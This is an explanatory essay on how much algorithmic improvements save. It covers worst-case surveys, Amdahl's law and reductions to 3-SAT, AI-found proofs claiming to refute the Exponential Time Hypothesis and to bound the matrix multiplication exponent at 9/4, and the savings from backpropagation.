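Sherry and Thompson chose their problems by looking at computing courses at 20 leading universities, picking out 11 subjects and taking one textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They kept a problem if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper dealt with it. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its running time grew more slowly in the worst case, meaning on the least favourable input of each size. The average family of algorithms had eight members but only 1.44 improvements on the first one.

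The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year at a problem size of a thousand, 15% at a million and 28% at a billion. These rates average a few sudden jumps over many years without progress. Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem, for example, made all their gains within about five years and have not improved since.

A worst-case measure doesn't require guessing which inputs people will use, but it can be far too pessimistic. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n places, and the best method with a guaranteed running time takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. For 24,978 places, that number has more than 7,500 digits. But the map of Sweden is nowhere near the worst case. In 2004, researchers proved that they had the shortest tour of 24,978 places there, using the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find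 The Best Answer?*.

The same measure would probably show none of CPLEX's 43,500-fold speed-up on its best-known test model, because the simplex method can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems. Sherry and Thompson also leave out most special cases, such as tables that are nearly all zeros, and tasks without an exactly correct answer, such as finding the edges of objects in a photograph. Their survey is therefore better evidence about classical algorithms than about AI.

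An earlier survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at measured performance instead of growth rates and found the same unevenness. In competitions, SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, became 5–15% faster a year, but the gains varied widely between problems. Some integer programming solvers roughly doubled in speed each year. That is close to the rate implied by the chained CPLEX comparison, so it may share that comparison's weakness. In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy had been shrinking steeply, although progress on some image tasks had recently sped up.

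For factoring whole numbers into primes, the survey could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while computing power grew 10,000-fold. The six domains were also a small sample, chosen for convenience. Integer programming had attracted attention because it had improved so much, and surveys that chose SAT problems after the fact showed much faster progress than the competitions did.

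### Shared parts and Amdahl's law

A gain on one problem can still reach another in three ways. A program for the second problem may use the improved algorithm as a component, someone may translate the second problem into the first, or someone may apply the idea behind the improvement to the second problem.

Sorting is part of many programs. Suppose one runs for 100 minutes and spends 10 of them sorting. A sorting method a million times faster would cut the 10 minutes to less than a thousandth of a second, but the program would still run for 90 minutes.

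Amdahl's law puts this in general terms. Let the old running time be 1, let p be the share that the improved part takes, and let s be the factor by which that part gets faster. The rest of the program still takes 1 − p, and the improved part now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If sorting takes 10% of a program's running time (p = 10%) and becomes a million times faster (s = 1,000,000), the whole program speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.0000001), or about 1.11. Making sorting only ten times faster would already give 1.10. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

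| Share of the old running time (p) | Overall speed-up if the part gets 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if the part gets a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 10 | 500,000 |

In the last row, everything outside the improved part takes only a millionth of the time, and it still halves the millionfold gain.

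The share p can change with problem size, so an improvement that hardly matters in a small test can matter a great deal in real use. Suppose a program spends 10% of its time sorting when it handles 1,000 records. It uses a poor sorting method whose work grows as n², while the rest of its work grows as n. With a million records, sorting takes a million times as long and the rest takes a thousand times as long. Sorting is then 99.1% of the total, and the limit on the overall speed-up rises from 1.11 to about 112.

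Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the program stays the same. When an operation becomes faster, programmers often find ways to use it for more of the work, as they did when they rewrote the multiplication of very long numbers to use Fourier transforms. The old value of p, the fraction of the original running time that the speedup applied to, then no longer limits the overall gain. For AI, the most important shared operation is matrix multiplication, because neural networks spend most of their computation on it.

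### Translating one problem into another

Someone can translate a problem into one that has a fast algorithm, run that algorithm and convert the answer back. The improved algorithm can then do nearly all of the computation. Many uses of linear and integer programming depend on such translations, and the team that proved the Swedish tour shortest relied on linear programs with cutting planes.

A reader commenting on the announcement of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* recalls a similar case in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Researchers solved planning problems about ten times faster by translating them for SAT solvers. The specialised planning programs improved within a year in response.

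But translating a problem into another usually makes it larger, so the faster algorithm has to save more work than the added size creates. 3-SAT is the best recent test, because so many problems translate into it.

3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook, Richard Karp and Leonid Levin laid the foundations for showing that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into 3-SAT. The translated problem may be larger, but its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the original size. A much faster algorithm for 3-SAT could therefore help with many other problems, provided the translation doesn't enlarge them so much that the gain is lost.

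### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers have reduced the worst-case number of steps for 3-SAT from 2ⁿ to about 1.307ⁿ, or 2 to the power 0.386n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the 0.386 can't fall all the way to zero, because there is some fixed c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps in the worst case. Hirsch (2026), in *The Exponential-Time Hypothesis*, was still asking students in April 2026 how far the exponent could fall, with n/5 and n/100 among the possibilities.

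On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had refuted the hypothesis. Leaving out a factor that grows only as a power of the problem's size, both algorithms take at most this many steps:

2 to the power C × n × (log log n) ÷ √(log n)

Here C is a constant. Since √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c, however small. The algorithms can also count the solutions, and they work for conditions with any fixed number of alternatives.

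*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. It uses three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, multiplying the number of solutions to each rule gives the wrong count.

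The method gradually changes the second rule's input from switch 2 to switch 3, using a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. At T = 0 this is the original puzzle. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. The value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 are therefore enough to calculate the original total, 5, without solving the connected puzzle directly.

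In a large puzzle the line becomes a curve, and the method needs the curve's value and several of its rates of change at a number of points. At each point, the method splits the puzzle into groups that are still linked by a few summaries, such as how many switches in a group are on, and tries every combination of values for those summaries. Making the groups smaller requires more summaries, and using fewer points requires more rates of change. Most of the difficulty in OpenAI's proof lies in limiting the computation from all of these at once.

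The result is very probably right, although its formal review was still under way in November. OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, are helping organise an independent examination, but they have warned that their participation doesn't certify the proof.

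The case against the hypothesis no longer depends only on the two companies' papers. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof that uses a somewhat slower algorithm. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an elementary 18-page proof, described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own.

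### Where the new algorithm helps

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks it is safe to assume that the hypothesis is false, though he has not checked the proof himself. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), he points out that the new algorithm does not improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem or Subset Sum, because translating either problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

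For the travelling salesman problem, the variables record which city comes at each position in the tour. Writing each city's number in binary takes about log₂ n variables per position, or about 10,000 variables for 1,000 cities, before adding any to keep track of distance. The translation therefore turns n cities into about n log₂ n variables. The new algorithm divides the exponent by only √(log n) ÷ log log n, which is much less than the log n factor that the translation adds. As a result, the translated problem needs more steps than the direct method's roughly 2ⁿ, and the gap grows with the number of cities.

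Subset Sum asks whether some of n given numbers add up exactly to a target. A straightforward translation into 3-SAT needs variables for each binary digit at each step of the addition, which means on the order of 10,000 variables for 100 numbers of 100 binary digits. The direct method splits the numbers into two halves, lists the possible sums of each half, and looks for a sum from each that together make the target. This takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps. To match that, a faster 3-SAT algorithm would have to cut the exponent from about 10,000 to about 50, a factor of about 200.

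The gain reaches some other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set, an example of which is finding the largest group of people in which no two are enemies. A translation can use one variable per person and one condition per pair of enemies, plus some way to count the group. But adding just one requirement, that the people chosen form a connected network of acquaintances, removes the advantage, because the natural translation again needs on the order of n log n variables.

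A translation can also fail by producing conditions that the new algorithm can't accept. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the example of choosing one of k options in each of k rows so that all the choices fit together. Using one variable per option takes k² variables, which is too many. Writing each choice in binary takes only about k log k variables, but the conditions then get longer as k grows, and the new algorithm requires conditions of fixed length.

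Researchers had mostly used translations in the other direction, to show that problems were hard. For example, a 3-SAT problem of size s becomes a map with about s² junctions, and the task is to find a round trip that visits each junction once. An algorithm that solved every such map with n junctions in about 2 to the power n^0.4 steps could also solve 3-SAT in about 2 to the power s^0.8 steps, which is far faster than the new 3-SAT algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to show that many of the old hardness results survive in slightly weaker form if researchers replace the refuted hypothesis with an older, weaker one from 1990.

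### An algorithm for impossibly large problems

Even for 3-SAT, the new algorithm is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. If C were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, it would beat the 1.307ⁿ method only from about n = 2⁵⁶⁰. For a million variables, it would take about 2 to the power 967,000 steps, compared with 2 to the power 386,000 for the older method. OpenAI's paper uses natural logarithms, which would lower the crossover to about 2²⁶¹ variables. That is about 4 × 10⁷⁸, still not far below the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

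The real constants appear to be far larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculated them for OpenAI's sharper method, on problems with a limited number of conditions per variable. The proof doesn't guarantee any advantage over trying every combination until the total number of variables and conditions is more than a billion binary digits long.

Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that the algorithm's running-time guarantee overtakes those of the best earlier methods at 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables. Improvements to the construction lower this to 2 to the power 8.6 billion, a number that would take about a gigabyte to store. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan, however well tuned, can beat the earlier methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The preprint has a single author, who wrote it with Anthropic's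 Claude models, so these figures need checking, but the algorithm would be useful only if they were too high by an enormous factor.

Williams told AFP that the result "opens up the possibility of much more efficient ways of computing" in many settings, while Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Impagliazzo is right about the algorithms published so far. Williams's hope depends on someone finding a different algorithm. The refutation makes that more plausible because it removes a reason to think none exists.

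SAT solvers in daily use gain nothing from the new bound. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) notes that these solvers often solve practical problems very efficiently already, though they still take exponential time in some cases.

### Applying the same idea again

An idea can carry over to other problems even when the algorithm doesn't. Dynamic programming, for example, solves each smaller version of a problem once, then stores the answer and reuses it. Sherry and Thompson's survey includes two problems whose running time this technique reduced from exponential to polynomial growth, meaning growth no faster than a fixed power of the problem size n. One is arranging a search tree so that common items are quick to find, and the other is finding the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations.

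A chain of 20 matrices can be multiplied in 1,767,263,190 different orders. The last step in any order multiplies the products of two shorter stretches of the chain, and the order that needs the least arithmetic for a given stretch doesn't depend on how the rest is multiplied. Dynamic programming therefore finds the best order for every stretch of two matrices, then three, and so on. It compares only 1,330 splits in total, about 1.3 million times fewer than the number of possible orders.

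Dynamic programming also helps with the travelling salesman problem, but not nearly enough to make it easy. It builds the best tour from the best routes through smaller sets of cities, each ending at a given city. For 20 cities, this takes about 400 million steps instead of checking about 10¹⁷ tours. But while a chain of n matrices has only about n²/2 stretches, n cities form 2ⁿ sets, so 100 cities would still take about 10³⁴ steps.

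Reusing a technique therefore doesn't reproduce its gain. Someone has to find the repeated work in the new problem, and the saving depends on how much there is. In KataGo, for example, only part of the saving came from techniques that other programs could reuse.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seem to rule out broad gains. They concern methods that look for a good value by testing possibilities one at a time, without repeating any, and choosing each test based on the results so far. All such methods perform equally well after any given number of tests when performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the possibilities.

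An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains either a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible arrangements, and the aim is to find a 1. One person opens the boxes from left to right. Another opens the left box first, then uses a clever rule to choose the next one. Both find a 1 on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two and on the third in one. The last arrangement has no 1. The clever rule doesn't help because, whatever the left box contains, each of the other two holds a 1 in exactly half of the remaining arrangements.

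Now suppose that the numbers never decrease from left to right. Only four arrangements remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. If any box contains a 1, starting from the right finds one on the first try, while starting from the left takes three tries for 001, two for 011 and one for 111. Starting from the right is now better because it uses the pattern in the numbers.

The theorem's average weights every arrangement equally, and almost all arrangements have no pattern. A table that assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such tables. Programs of up to 100,000 bytes can produce at most about 2 to the power 800,000 of them, a vanishingly small share. The problems people care about come from maps, physical laws, languages and work schedules, and most of them have much shorter descriptions than a random table needs. An average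 dominated by random tables is therefore almost useless for predicting how a method will perform on these problems.

The theorem also counts tests, not computation, and it assumes that the only way to learn about a possibility is to test it. The fast Fourier transform and multigrid save computation by using what is known about the problem before testing, so the theorem doesn't limit their gains.

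The no free lunch theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every kind of problem, because an advantage on some problems must come with a disadvantage on others. A method can still do well on most problems people have and badly on random ones that nobody needs to solve. Its gains reach more problems when the patterns it uses are common. Text, images and sound have enough in common that the transformer, a single network design, can learn from all three. An improvement in training transformers can therefore help with many tasks at once, though it may help with some much more than others.

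## Matrix multiplication: the operation nearly all AI computation shares

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, because each layer multiplies every token's list of numbers by a table, or matrix, of numbers learned in training. When the network processes many tokens at once, their lists form a second matrix, and the layer multiplies the two together.

Matrix multiplication makes up perhaps 99.9% of the arithmetic in a large language model. At that share, a tenfold gain in matrix multiplication would cut the total about 9.9-fold, and improving any other single operation would save far less. By Amdahl's law, the remaining 0.1% would still limit the overall gain to 1,000-fold.

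### Seven products instead of eight

The ordinary method computes each entry of the answer by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results. For two n × n matrices, the answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the total is n³, or eight when n = 2.

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are:

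p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)

p₂ = (c + d)e

p₃ = a(f − h)

p₄ = d(g − e)

p₅ = (a + b)h

p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)

p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The entries in the first row of the answer are p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅. Those in the second row are p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. If the letters a to h are the numbers 1 to 8, the top-left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, the same as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

The method replaces one multiplication with 14 extra additions and subtractions, which isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But the formulas never swap the order of two factors, so each letter can stand for a block of a larger matrix. Multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them, and the same method can be used to compute each of the seven block products.

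Each time Strassen's method halves the blocks, it reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 8/7. For matrices 1,024 wide, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 1,073,741,824 multiplications for the ordinary method and 282,475,249 for Strassen's, a 3.8-fold reduction. A matrix 16,384 wide can be halved 14 times, for a reduction of (8/7)¹⁴, or about 6.5-fold.

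That ideal figure ignores additions. If an addition takes as long as a multiplication, it is best to stop halving when the blocks are 8 wide and multiply those by the ordinary method. The total number of operations then falls by a factor of about 3.3.

### What Strassen's method saves on a GPU

Programmers get much less than that in practice. They usually apply only one or two levels of Strassen's method, which can make a multiplication at most 14% or 31% faster. On Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, Jianyu Huang, Chenhan Yu and Robert van de Geijn achieved speedups of up to 11% with one level and 19% with two.

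The main obstacle is memory traffic. In ordinary matrix multiplication, the chip uses each fetched number many times. When it adds two blocks, it fetches two numbers and stores one for every addition. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 590 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one such number to or from memory.

One level of Strassen's method needs 18 block additions, each on blocks with n²/4 entries, so a simple program moves about 13.5n² numbers to and from memory. An H100 could do roughly 8,000n² operations in that time. The method saves an eighth of the ordinary 2n³ operations, or n³/4, so by this estimate it breaks even only when the matrices are about 32,000 wide. A careful program can lower this threshold by doing the additions while it loads the blocks for multiplication.

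The same estimate for a V100 working with 32-bit numbers gives about 3,800. The H100's threshold is much higher because the H100 has circuits built specifically for ordinary multiplication of small matrices. These circuits made multiplication much faster, while memory speed improved far less.

Strassen's method also increases rounding error. It adds entries of the same matrix before multiplying, and low-precision formats can't always store the sums exactly. Some of the 8-bit formats used in AI can store 16 and 18 but not 17, so 16 + 1 becomes 16. If a later step subtracts the 16, the result is 0 instead of 1. The ordinary method avoids this particular loss because it doesn't add entries before multiplying. A program can store the sums with more digits, but then the multiplications take more computation.

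According to a post in the forum discussion *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, Strassen's method has probably never been included in a commonly used library for matrix multiplication. The drawbacks listed in the post are extra storage, weaker guarantees on rounding error and a smaller benefit for tall or wide matrices.

### Small schemes found by AI

Strassen's method saves work by applying one small scheme recursively, so a better small scheme would save more at every level of the recursion. If a scheme multiplies k × k matrices with r multiplications, using it recursively on n × n matrices takes a number of operations that grows as n to the power log r ÷ log k. Strassen's scheme multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications, so its exponent is about 2.807.

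In 2022 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, an AI system that learned to find schemes for multiplying matrices with fewer products. It did so by playing a game in which it chose one product per move and tried to finish in as few moves as possible. It multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products, where two levels of Strassen's method take 49. *Will Strassen's Matrix Mult Alg ever be practical?* (2022), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compared the scheme's exponent, 2.777, with Strassen's, then added the correction that the 47-product scheme works only in arithmetic on 0 and 1 where 1 + 1 = 0. Neural networks can't use it because their matrices hold decimal numbers.

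DeepMind also had AlphaTensor search for schemes that run fast on particular chips. For matrices about 10,000 wide, these ran around 11% faster than the ordinary method, compared with 7% for Strassen's.

In 2025 another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a 4 × 4 scheme with 48 products that works for complex numbers, and mathematicians soon found versions that don't need complex numbers. AlphaEvolve has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps those that score best on an automatic test. Abraham Waksman had already used only 46 products in 1970, but his scheme swaps the order of factors, so it fails when the entries are themselves matrices. Many reports called 49 a record unbroken since 1969. *Strassen, minus one* points out that DeepMind claimed only to have improved on the best result "in this setting".

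Using 48 products instead of 49 would save about another 13% if done at all seven levels of a matrix 16,384 wide, but only 2% if done once. AlphaEvolve has also tuned how Google's chips do ordinary matrix multiplication, but that gain comes from better implementation.

The best general schemes for 3 × 3 matrices need 23 products, which gives a worse exponent than Strassen's. A scheme would need 21 or fewer to improve on his exponent. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a proof from October 2026 that at least 21 are necessary in any number system, and another that 23 is the minimum for arithmetic on 0 and 1. Any 3 × 3 scheme better than Strassen's would therefore have exactly 21 products and an exponent of 2.771.

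### The exponent, from 2.807 to 2.371177

Theorists study the lowest exponent that any method can approach, called the matrix multiplication exponent and written ω (omega). *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Holtz, 2025) explains that ω also determines how the computation required by direct methods for other matrix problems grows, including methods for solving systems of equations.

The last column of the table shows n³ divided by n to the power of the bound, for n = 16,384. It leaves out constant factors, which are too large for any method after Strassen's first to reach the figure shown.

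| Date | Upper bound on ω | Source of the bound | Gain at n = 16,384, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 3 | Ordinary method | 1 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen | 6.5 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method | 157 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 426 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues | 446.1 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind and university researchers | 446.8 |
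| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI | 1,448 |

Every improvement between 1986 and August 2026 came from the laser method. It starts with a large calculation that takes few operations for its size and contains many overlapping matrix products, then sets parts of it to zero until separate matrix products remain. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) describes later work as a continued effort to lose less in this step. Researchers analyse the resulting algorithms only to obtain a bound, and nobody runs them.

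The August 2026 bound comes from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026). To get a good bound from the laser method, researchers have to choose thousands of numbers that describe which parts to keep. Dupont and colleagues reformulated this problem so that they could adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000, using techniques like those for training neural networks. This lowered the bound by 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve improve the optimisation program, which lowered the bound by another 0.000065, about 40% of the total improvement. Even if constant factors did not matter, the total improvement would reduce the work at n = 16,384 by 0.16%.

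### OpenAI's upper bound of 9/4

OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4 (2.25) is in a manuscript dated 2 October 2026, which the company released four days later with hundreds of others. Some press accounts have mixed up the order of the results. NDTV, for example, gives OpenAI's October bound as 2.371177, which is DeepMind's figure from August.

The proof starts from the fact that polynomials can be multiplied with fewer products than the ordinary method uses, and it doesn't use the laser method. The ordinary way to multiply p + qx by r + sx takes four products, but three are enough: pr, qs and (p + q)(r + s). The middle coefficient, ps + qr, is the last of these minus the other two. In general, multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 products instead of ab.

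OpenAI found a way to convert polynomial products into matrix products. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a simpler version of the argument. Let V(a, b) be the amount of matrix multiplication that one such polynomial product can be turned into, measured by the number of products the ordinary method would need and averaged over many copies. It obeys three rules:

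V(1, b) = b

V(a, b − 1) + V(a, b + 1) ≤ 2V(a, b)

V(a, 4a − 1) ≥ 3V(a, a)

Under the middle rule, each extra coefficient adds no more than the one before it. The rules and the symmetry between a and b together imply that V(a, a) grows at least as fast as a to the power 4/3.

A rough argument shows where 4/3 comes from. Suppose V(a, a) grows as a to some power d. Making both polynomials 1% longer raises V by about d%, so making only one of them 1% longer raises it by about d/2%. Lengthening one polynomial from a to about 4a coefficients is an increase of about 300%. Since the gains never speed up, this raises V by at most about 300 × d/2%. The last rule requires a rise of about 200%, so d must be at least 4/3.

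Multiplying the polynomials takes about 2a products. For large a, r products can therefore replace roughly r^(4/3) ordinary ones. The ordinary method needs n³ products, and setting r^(4/3) = n³ gives r = n^(9/4).

This upper bound has had far more scrutiny than most of OpenAI's October results. Doğan and colleagues prove it for every number system, whereas OpenAI had proved it only for the complex numbers, and they have checked their version separately in Lean. They also cite several other new proofs, two of which construct explicit algorithms. In one intermediate result, they apply the new technique to a construction that Strassen published in 1987 and get a bound of 2.3212 in a few lines, which is lower than any bound from forty years of work on the laser method.

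*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) shows that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. It also extends the result to non-square matrices. The ordinary method takes n⁵ products to multiply an n² × n matrix by an n × n² one. The new bound is slightly above n⁴, the number of entries in the answer.

None of this gives a program that anyone could use. Vrana and Zuiddam (2026), in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*, describe the proof's output as a family of schemes for blocks a⁸ wide, with the exponent

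(9/4) × log(2a − 1) ÷ log a

This exponent approaches 9/4 only as a grows without limit. To beat the ordinary method's exponent of 3, a must be at least 7, which makes the blocks 5.8 million wide. Beating Strassen's exponent takes a = 15 and blocks 2.6 billion wide, and beating DeepMind's August bound takes blocks more than 10⁴⁴ wide. The matrices would have to be larger still, because each scheme reaches its stated efficiency only when many copies are combined into a larger multiplication. This is therefore a galactic algorithm, meaning one that is faster only for matrices too large to fit in any computer.

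### The claimed lower bound

The exponent ω is at least 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries to write down. Until November 2026 nobody had proved that ω is greater than 2, and many researchers expected it to equal 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

In a 111-page preprint dated 24 November, OpenAI claims that ω is exactly 9/4. The paper states that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, no matter how many additions and subtractions are used.

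The proof works by contradiction, according to the technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). The proof considers an apparently unrelated task, checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated item. With a faster way to multiply matrices, this check would take fewer operations than an established lower bound allows.

OpenAI has also published a Lean proof, but it covers only calculations without division. This gap may matter less than it seems, because Strassen proved in 1973 that division can't reduce the number of multiplications and divisions for this kind of problem when the entries are real or complex numbers. Outside experts still have to compare the Lean statements with the paper and check the parts the Lean proof doesn't cover.

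iXBT found no announcement of an independent review when the preprint appeared. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026), written soon afterwards, treats the lower bound as an assumption. A sign error led to OpenAI's three withdrawals in October, according to Xataka. The Lean proof makes a similar slip unlikely here, so the claim is probably right, but it is much less secure than the upper bound.

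### The most that an exact method can save

Regardless of OpenAI's claim, no exact method can reduce the number of steps in multiplying two n×n matrices by more than about a factor of n. The ordinary method takes n³ products, and any exact method needs at least on the order of n² steps to read every entry of both matrices and write the n² entries of the answer. A millionfold reduction therefore needs matrices at least a million wide.

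If OpenAI's lower bound holds, the limit is much tighter:

n³ ÷ (n^(9/4)/2) = 2n^(3/4)

This reaches a million only when n is about 40 million. The table compares these limits with the widths of some open models, whose developers publish their designs.

| Width n | Where it occurs | Strassen, ideal | Limit from reading and writing | Limit if OpenAI's claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | One expert in DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 4.3 | 2,048 | 609 |
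| 7,168 | Main width of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 (2025) | 5.5 | 7,168 | 1,558 |
| 16,384 | Main width of Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 6.5 | 16,384 | 2,896 |
| 1 million | – | 14 | 1 million | 63,000 |
| 40 million | – | 29 | 40 million | 1 million |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is unusually wide, but would have to be about 60 times wider for the looser limit to reach a million and about 2,400 times wider for the tighter one. A single matrix a million wide holds a trillion numbers, as many as all the matrices in Kimi K2 together. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but is less than half as wide, because its developers made it larger by adding experts, small networks that work side by side. Each token passes through only a few of them.

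Most of the matrix products in a model aren't square either. Multiplying a p × q matrix by a q × r matrix takes pqr multiplications by the ordinary method, while any exact method has to read pq and qr entries and write pr. The largest possible speedup is therefore a factor of about the smallest of p, q and r. During training, p is the number of tokens processed together, which can be in the millions, so the model's widths set the limit. When a model writes a reply for a single user, p is 1 and each weight is used once per token, so no exact method for arbitrary weights can save anything.

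### What escapes the limit

The limit applies to exact products of arbitrary matrices. A developer can get around it by accepting an approximate answer, using matrices with a known pattern, or doing fewer matrix multiplications.

Checking a product, for example, takes much less computation than finding it, if a small chance of error is acceptable. Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced a method in the 1970s that multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed answer by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. One round takes on the order of n² steps and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Twenty rounds miss a wrong answer less than once in a million tries, and at n = 16,384 they take about 270 times fewer operations than ordinary multiplication. Running a neural network requires the product itself, but small errors are often tolerable, so developers can run models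 with less precise numbers.

Multiplying by a matrix that has a pattern can also take far less work. If nine tenths of its entries are zero and the program can skip them, only a tenth of the multiplications remain. If a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix equals the product of a 16,384 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 16,384 one, multiplying a list of numbers by the two narrow matrices in turn takes 1/128 as many multiplications. Trained matrices rarely have such a pattern exactly. Imposing one changes the model's outputs, so the developer has to test whether its answers are still as good.

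Developers can also reduce the number of multiplications a model needs. The model can use fewer parameters for each token, learn from fewer tokens or write shorter answers. If it still performs as well, they have saved computation without a faster way to multiply matrices, and the limits above don't apply to that saving.

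## Training costs: what better algorithms have saved

Backpropagation, the method behind nearly all neural network training, can reduce the computation in a training step by a factor of hundreds of millions compared with the obvious method. Algorithmic improvements since then have saved much less, and researchers disagree about how much.

### Backpropagation

To train a network, a program measures the network's error on some examples, works out how fast the error changes as each parameter changes, and shifts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The list of these rates of change is the gradient.

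The obvious way to find the gradient is to change each parameter slightly in turn, run the network again and measure how the error changes. Each run is a forward pass, so a network with a billion parameters would need about a billion forward passes per update.

Backpropagation finds the same rates by working backwards from the error. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one parameter, then multiplies the result by another. With an input of 2 and parameters of 3 and 4, the middle value is 6 and the output is 24. If the right answer is 20 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 16. The program then calculates:

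1. A small rise in the output raises the error 8 times as much.
2. The output is 6 times the second parameter, so that parameter's rate is 8 × 6 = 48.
3. The output is also 4 times the middle value, so the middle value's rate is 8 × 4 = 32.
4. The middle value is 2 times the first parameter, so that parameter's rate is 32 × 2 = 64.

Nudging the first parameter from 3 to 3.001 gives the same answer, since the error rises by about 0.064. But nudging repeats the whole calculation for each parameter, while backpropagation calculates the 8 once and uses it for both. In a deep network, backpropagation uses the rates for one layer to help calculate the rates for every earlier layer.

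For each token, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass takes about four. Computing a gradient by backpropagation therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however large the network is. Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time takes about one forward pass per parameter, so with a billion parameters, backpropagation reduces the computation by a factor of about 333 million.

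That figure compares backpropagation with a calculation nobody would run on a large network. A program can instead estimate the gradient by nudging all the parameters at once in random directions, which takes only two forward passes. The estimate is very rough, so training needs many more steps, and the practical gain from backpropagation depends on how many more.

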